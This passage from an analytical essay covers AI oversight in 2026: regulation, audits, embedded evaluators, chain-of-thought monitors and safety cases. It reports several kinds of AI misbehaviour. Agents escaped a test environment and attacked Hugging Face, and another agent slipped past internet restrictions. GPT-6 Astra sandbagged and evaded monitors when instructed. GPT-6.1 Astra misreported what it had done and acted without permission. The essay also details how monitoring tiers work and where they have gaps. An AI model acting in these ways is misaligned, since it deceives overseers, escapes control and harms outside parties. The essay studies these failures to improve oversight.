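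The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to someone being detained.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A hospital's treatment-planning AI would probably be in the later group.

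According to the regulation, the delay was mainly because the technical standards on how providers should comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

Some systems will have even longer to comply, because a provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This matters less for systems that change often, but it gives providers a reason not to update old designs.

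The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. It softens a separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce requirements similar to the EU's but less specific, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

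### Why compliance is hard to test

The same paper argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but to test whether a physician overrides the right plans, the inspector would have to give her both faulty and sound plans and measure her miss rate and false alarm rate.

The result would also depend on more than the AI. A physician who passes the test while reviewing 20 plans a day might fail it with 480. Her result might also become invalid after the next software update, or after six months in which she grew used to approving everything. The provider controls the software but not her working day, so it is unclear who would be responsible for a bad result.

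Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate. The physicians in the heart-sound trial accepted many faulty recommendations, although they were free to disregard the AI. A regulator who checked only whether they had that freedom would have found nothing wrong, which is consistent with Green's worry that oversight policies can legitimise flawed systems.

Testing becomes harder still once the AI is above expert level, because the inspector can plant only faults that specialists recognise.

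### Auditors from outside

California and New York rely mainly on developers' own documents and reports. OpenAI (2026) published one such document in May, explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In July, Illinois added a tier of oversight outside the company with SB 315, the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models.

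According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

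Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, but the developer writes the framework. A company could pass by covering every required topic, promising little and keeping its promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

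Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October. Morrison Foerster mentions no power for the auditor to block a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger penalty is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company the audit duty covers.

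Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the law defines these narrowly. If an AI escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company, this counts as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Without a death or injury, it might still count as a critical safety incident if the AI deceived its developer to get around monitoring and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

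The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, would also require independent audits, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and can examine a model before it is finished. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

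On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the models for subverting their developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
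- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

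thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each organisation some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. That criticism seems right. An employee can follow up something odd that she comes across, whereas an evaluator with selected access depends more on someone having known in advance where to look.

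Even so, the evaluators can examine training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models while OpenAI still has time to change them. An annual auditor might arrive months after a release. Apollo's four months will end in 2027, so in 2026 nobody could judge the arrangement by its results.

### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI's own oversight relies heavily on AI verifiers. Some of them read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how cases moved up the tiers in August:

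1. Small programs called classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. If they find a possible problem, automated investigators examine the model's actions, the available reasoning and the sequence of events.
3. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research staff.
4. The staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

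The last step sensibly defaults to a pause when there is doubt. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so an AI agent could continue for about an hour before anyone stops it. The staff also can't catch anything the automated tiers don't send them. OpenAI estimated that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

Chain-of-thought monitoring works best when a model that is doing something wrong writes that down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the new model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

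According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation undetected, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning.

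These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

The drop in flags is hard to interpret if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80. If Astra misbehaves in 80 and the monitor catches only 40, flags fall by half although misbehaviour falls by only a fifth. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is better aligned, so some of the improvement is probably real. Measuring how much is real would require faults that someone could identify without the monitor.

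Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which can run the same internal layers repeatedly before writing the next token. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people couldn't read the models' reasoning at all. They weren't necessarily claiming that it had made Astra harder to monitor.

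OpenAI now recommends hiding a model's chain of thought from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. The precaution protects chain-of-thought monitoring from one kind of training pressure, but it can't ensure that a model writes down what it is thinking.

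### A safety case before training

Monitoring begins once a model is running. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

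OpenAI calls this an aspiration. It concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

The financial journalist 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training). After the training team has made its case, someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

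Giving every reviewer a veto lowers the chance that an unsafe run goes ahead. If three reviewers would each approve 30% of unsafe runs and judged independently, all three would approve only 2.7%. But they read the same documents and work for the same company, so the true figure is probably higher. The dissent report may be the more valuable safeguard, because all three reviewers can learn from it about a problem the training team overlooked.

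The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, but not a model's use inside or outside the company. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, from research to use by employees and then by the public. The process is now more complete, but its success still depends on whether senior leaders are willing to delay a product.

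### How much research Claude leads

As AI systems take over more research, their developers also need to know how much human work has become supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work.

If the total amount of research stayed the same, the amount that people had to supervise in this way grew more than 26-fold in six months. The measure doesn't show how closely they supervised it or how many errors they missed. A hospital would leave out the same information if it reported only the share of plans written by its AI.

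Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings could be too generous to Claude, since AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them. But even if the true share was half as high, it still rose very quickly. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case warned about this kind of gradual handover.

Anthropic could use planted errors to test whether human supervision becomes weaker as Claude leads more of the work.

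### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious failure of oversight in 2026 came in July, when AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

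According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also from August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The human tier at OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that the company's own agents had probably been responsible.

Containment, the barriers that should have kept the agents inside the test, failed first. In November, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on such barriers alone for highly capable models. Monitoring could have been a second tier, but OpenAI extended it to many more activities only after the attack. This suggests the main problem was how little the monitors covered.

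Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to get the models out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

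The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. If the employees' account is right, the lower tier recognised a danger and escalated it, and the upper tier declined to act. Better detection wouldn't have solved that problem. No one can know whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, also blames the company's culture more than its rules. He argues that AI companies need the care and redundant safeguards of nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

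### Repairs, and another escape

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its test environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

In September, another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. The company paused training on its most capable models. The known consequences were much smaller than in July, but the second escape shows that two months of repairs had not closed every gap.

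By November, OpenAI held that frontier training should take place without live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its systems, to find weaknesses before an agent in training does. This is a sensible test because the attackers are about as capable as the systems OpenAI needs to contain, but the next generation could still find a weakness that those models missed.

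### Problems that appeared during use

Tests before release can also miss faults that appear only when people use a system for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured.

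OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, started monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The pre-deployment tests had failed, but limiting the model to internal use gave the company a chance to notice problems before the public had access.

A limited trial of this kind works only if someone notices the failure and the early harm is small. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in the company's testing process, so keeping a model internal doesn't always contain its mistakes.

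### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's internal checks worked better in September, when the company cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside services when this might be unsafe (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

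This was a veto by people with the authority to stop a release. It is good evidence that OpenAI can act on a bad test result, but weaker evidence that people can oversee an AI above expert level. People can often check a model's account of its actions against a record, even if the task was too hard for them. The decision would have been much harder if the warning had been a subtle flaw in the model's research.

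OpenAI also lost less from the veto than it might have. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further for future versions. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model were profitable, popular in testing and dangerous in a way few customers would notice.

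An expert veto also worked in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the maintainer of an open-source program, who decides which changes go into it, rejected malicious code. One rejection doesn't show how often other maintainers would accept similar changes.

### Rules that competitors share

A company that vetoes its own release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. thezvi pointed out that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in a strong position. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could reduce the pressure to release if its members had to meet the same requirements.

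OpenAI has since suggested what such requirements might look like. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, describes proposed thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, and OpenAI's own results on that measure had worsened with GPT-6 Astra. The proposal doesn't specify where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
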